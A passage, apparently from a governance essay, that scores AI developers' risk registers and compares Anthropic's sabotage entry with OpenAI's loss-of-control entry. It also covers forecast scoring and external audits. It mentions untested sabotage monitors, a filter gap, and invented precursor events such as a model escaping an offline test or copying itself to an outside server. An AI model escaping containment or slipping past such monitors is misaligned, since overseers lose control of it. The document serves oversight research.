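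| Safeguards checked in operation | Recent attempts to defeat the running safeguard, everywhere people use the model | A description of the safeguard, or tests of it in only one place |
| Named owners and dates | A job title and a deadline for each action, with a record of missed deadlines | Shared responsibility and "ongoing" work |
| Updates triggered by evidence | An entry that changed soon after an incident or a bad test result | Changes only at scheduled reviews |
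| Decisions traceable to an entry | A dated decision that cites the entry and would otherwise have been different | Releases and budgets that never refer to the register |
| Independent review | A published opinion from someone who saw the unredacted text and the records behind it | A review of the public version only |

An auditor could test the sixth criterion by looking for the register entry behind each of the company's ten most important safety decisions of the year, then for a decision that followed from each of the five highest-rated entries. If both searches found few matches, the register probably had little influence on the company's decisions.

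A reader should look first at the worst of the seven results rather than average them, because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a register has a 90% chance each of listing a rare harm, rating it correctly and being up to date, but only a 20% chance that the safeguard works. The average is 72.5%, but if the four are independent, the chance that all of them go right is only about 15% (0.9³ × 0.2).

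### Applying the criteria to two entries

The table shows how well the sabotage entry in Anthropic's February 2026 report and the loss-of-control entry in OpenAI's May 2026 framework meet these criteria, taking into account what the companies did afterwards.

| Criterion | Anthropic: sabotage | OpenAI: loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Rare and unlisted harms | Partial. Eight detailed pathways, but none for a rare, simple action, and no estimate of how many it missed | Partial. A broad heading that covers many accidents, but internal models only "in some cases" |
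| Ratings that could be proved wrong | Partial. An undefined phrase, but with named events that would cast doubt on the claims behind it | Fail. No current rating, and mostly provisional tiers |
| Safeguards checked in operation | Fail. Anthropic had not tested its monitors end to end | Fail. The entry doesn't mention the sandboxes that were meant to contain the models |
| Owners and dates | Partial. Two officials approve the report, and a separate roadmap has dates but no owners | Fail. Two legal entities are responsible, and safeguards have no dates |
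| Updates triggered by evidence | Pass. Anthropic reassessed the risk in April for a stronger model and raised the rating in August after incidents | Partial. An incident can trigger a review, but the rewrite OpenAI announced was of a different document |
| Decisions traceable to an entry | Not shown | Partial. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra over alignment tests, but hasn't publicly linked this to a tier |
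| Independent review | Partial. METR saw unpublished material when it reviewed the pilot and the August chapter, but did not independently check the incidents | Not shown. EU officials can read the full framework, but no outside opinion of this entry appears to be public |

Anthropic does better than OpenAI, though the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI publishes its results for each model separately, in system cards. Including those would probably improve OpenAI's result for ratings, but not for owners.

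Failure on the third criterion is the most serious because both companies relied on safeguards that let models through. It is also fairly easy to fix. Anthropic could plant harmless imitations of sabotage in its internal systems and publish the share that its monitors catch, and OpenAI could publish a similar figure for its sandboxes.

Anthropic's policy doesn't require a figure of this kind. At the threshold for sabotage, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that their models will not do anything that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe. The evidence could include code review, limits on what models can reach, tests of their abilities and honesty, and monitoring. The policy doesn't specify how well the monitoring has to work, so a developer that caught 99% of planted attempts and one that caught 50% could both claim to meet the standard.

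### Scoring forecasts of precursors

Even a register that passes all seven criteria could contain a badly wrong probability. Weather forecasters find such errors by comparing their forecasts with what happens. A common measure is the Brier score:

**Brier score = mean of (forecast − outcome)²**

The forecast is a probability between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

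The score rewards honest forecasts. If an event has a true probability *p* and the forecast is *f*, the expected score is (*f* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is smallest when *f* equals *p*.

Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for catastrophes. Suppose the true risk is 1% a year, and one developer forecasts 1% while another forecasts 0.01%. The second developer gets the better score in any year without a catastrophe. There is about a 90% chance of ten such years in a row (0.99^10), so the second developer will probably look better for a decade. Even in the long run, being wrong by a factor of 100 worsens the expected Brier score by only about 0.0001.

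But developers can forecast precursors, events that would come before a catastrophe and that happen often enough to be counted. In this invented example, two developers each make four forecasts about their own systems for the next six months, and the same events then happen at both.

| Precursor | Developer A | Developer B | Happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches the internet from a test that should be offline | 10% | 60% | Yes |
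| A model attacks a real outside system during a test | 5% | 20% | No |
| Staff find a safeguard that has been off for more than a week | 5% | 30% | Yes |
| A model copies itself to an outside server | 1% | 5% | No |
| **Brier score** | **0.43** | **0.17** | |

For the first forecast, A adds (0.10 − 1)² = 0.81 to its total, while B adds only (0.60 − 1)² = 0.16. A's final score is worse than if it had answered 50% to every question. If A has also rated its risk of a catastrophe "very low", and that rating depends on tests staying offline and safeguards staying on, readers have a reason to doubt the rating.

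Four forecasts are too few to prove much, especially when one weak security team could cause several of the events. A developer would need dozens of forecasts over several periods. It should also choose precursors with a reasonable chance of happening, because the Brier score barely distinguishes between very small probabilities. If an event happens after one developer gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.01%, their scores are 0.98 and 0.9998. The logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, separates them better, at 4.6 and 9.2.

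Scoring also depends on somebody noticing the precursor. If Anthropic had scored such forecasts in February 2026, it would have recorded no break-in and given itself a good mark, because it had not yet discovered the one in January. A developer that never searches its records could get excellent scores for low forecasts. An outsider should therefore determine whether precursors occurred, and revise old scores when new evidence appears.

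Even if a developer forecast precursors well, the last steps of its threat model would remain untested. It might predict sandbox escapes very well and still be badly wrong about how often an escape would lead to a disaster.

### External review and audits

Anthropic's policy uses outsiders mainly to judge its reasoning about risk, while the audits that Illinois will require from 2028 check compliance.

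| Feature | External review under Anthropic's policy | Audit under Illinois law |
|---|---|---|
| When | If the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks, or if a heavily redacted report covers a model past the automated research threshold | Every year |
| Main question | Are the evidence and reasoning good enough, and does the reviewer disagree? | Did the developer substantially comply, and do its internal controls work? |
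| Material | The risk report, with only legally necessary cuts | Unredacted versions of the published documents |
| Who chooses the outsider | Anthropic, after consulting its board and with the trust's approval | The developer |
| Independence | No financial interest or close personal ties; should not depend entirely on AI companies for its success | No financial interest; fee can't depend on the result |
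| Publication | Public findings, except that a review the trust requests may be private | A summary and a redacted copy of the report |

The external review is a better check on a rating than the Illinois audit, because a reviewer can say that "very low" should be "medium", while an auditor has no duty to do so. METR raised this kind of objection to the February chapter on automated research. Anthropic says it will restrict what reviewers publish only to protect confidential information.

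But the policy seldom requires a review. Williams and Freund describe the conditions as narrow and conclude that the company will for now be "grading its own homework" in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the AI governance research organisation GovAI. The trust's newer power to request a review helps only if the trust uses it. Anthropic can also do more than the policy requires, and says it is working towards regular reviews.

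The timing of the review is another weakness. Anthropic sends the report to reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report. The review can embarrass the company or influence the next report, but it may come too late to affect the decision that the current report is meant to justify. Anthropic says it will try to move the review earlier.

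Anthropic may also give different sections to different reviewers, which makes sense because few people are expert in both virology and AI deception. But the reviewers might then all miss a cause that disables safeguards described in two sections at once, so at least one reviewer should read the whole report.

An Illinois audit is more regular, but the filter gap shows why its details matter. A reviewer who read Anthropic's February report would have found an accurate description of a good filter, while an auditor who examined internal controls might have asked for proof that the filter was running. Even then, if people used the models through 20 channels and one lacked a filter, an auditor who tested four at random would have only a 20% chance of finding the gap.

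Anthropic's closest equivalent to the Illinois audit is the yearly outside review of procedures in its policy. A developer needs outsiders to check its reasoning and compliance, and also to attack its running safeguards. Neither the audit nor the review clearly requires such attacks. OpenAI's agreements with METR and Apollo Research come closer to this.

### Objections to scoring registers

Companies may write their registers to score well on the criteria used to judge them. Stelling and colleagues found that companies outside the five leading developers got the best result on 24 of their 65 criteria. One possible reason is that companies with less capable models face less pressure to carry out their promises, so they can more easily make ambitious ones.

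California's law partly counteracts this by fining companies that break their frameworks. Fines alone would encourage vague promises, but scorecards give credit for firm ones, whether or not the company keeps them, so the two together favour firm promises that a company expects to keep. Scorers can also make their tests harder to prepare for by asking for operating records that they pick at random.

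Attaching consequences to ratings can also discourage developers from giving high ones. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic rewrote its policy partly because crossing a threshold could require very expensive safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. The sixth criterion could have the same effect, because it requires ratings to change decisions. Removing the consequences would reduce this pressure but make the ratings less useful. It would be better for someone not responsible for the release to decide the rating, or at least to publish a second one.

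A harder objection is that candid companies attract the most criticism. Anthropic's reports give critics hundreds of claims to dispute, including failures that outsiders would not otherwise have discovered, while a rival that publishes ten vague pages gives them almost nothing. Scorers who count only the faults they can see therefore encourage companies to hide their faults.

Scorers can reduce this effect by treating missing evidence as no better than a fail. The Future of Life Institute gives the four companies without safety frameworks failing or near-failing grades in that category. Its reviewers were less consistent about whistleblowing. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported any retaliation. If a company has no clear channel for reporting retaliation, a lack of reports is poor evidence that none occurred.

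Scorers should also give credit for faults that a company finds and discloses itself. The filter gap should lower Anthropic's score for safeguards, and disclosing it should raise the company's score for reporting. These scores should be kept separate because a combined grade would hide both facts.

Finally, some evidence is unsafe to publish. A list of successful jailbreaks or the details of an unrepaired gap in monitoring would help attackers. But most of the criteria don't require publishing the dangerous part. A company can publish the share of attacks that its filter stopped without describing the attacks, or disclose a gap after repairing it. For the other criteria, a reviewer can read the evidence in private and publish a verdict.

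Readers then have to trust the reviewer, and there are few reviewers to choose from. METR, for example, has reviewed Anthropic's reports and has an agreement to assess OpenAI's training. Williams and Freund note Anthropic's argument that no well-established organisations do this work, and reply that a commitment to hire such organisations would encourage people to set them up.
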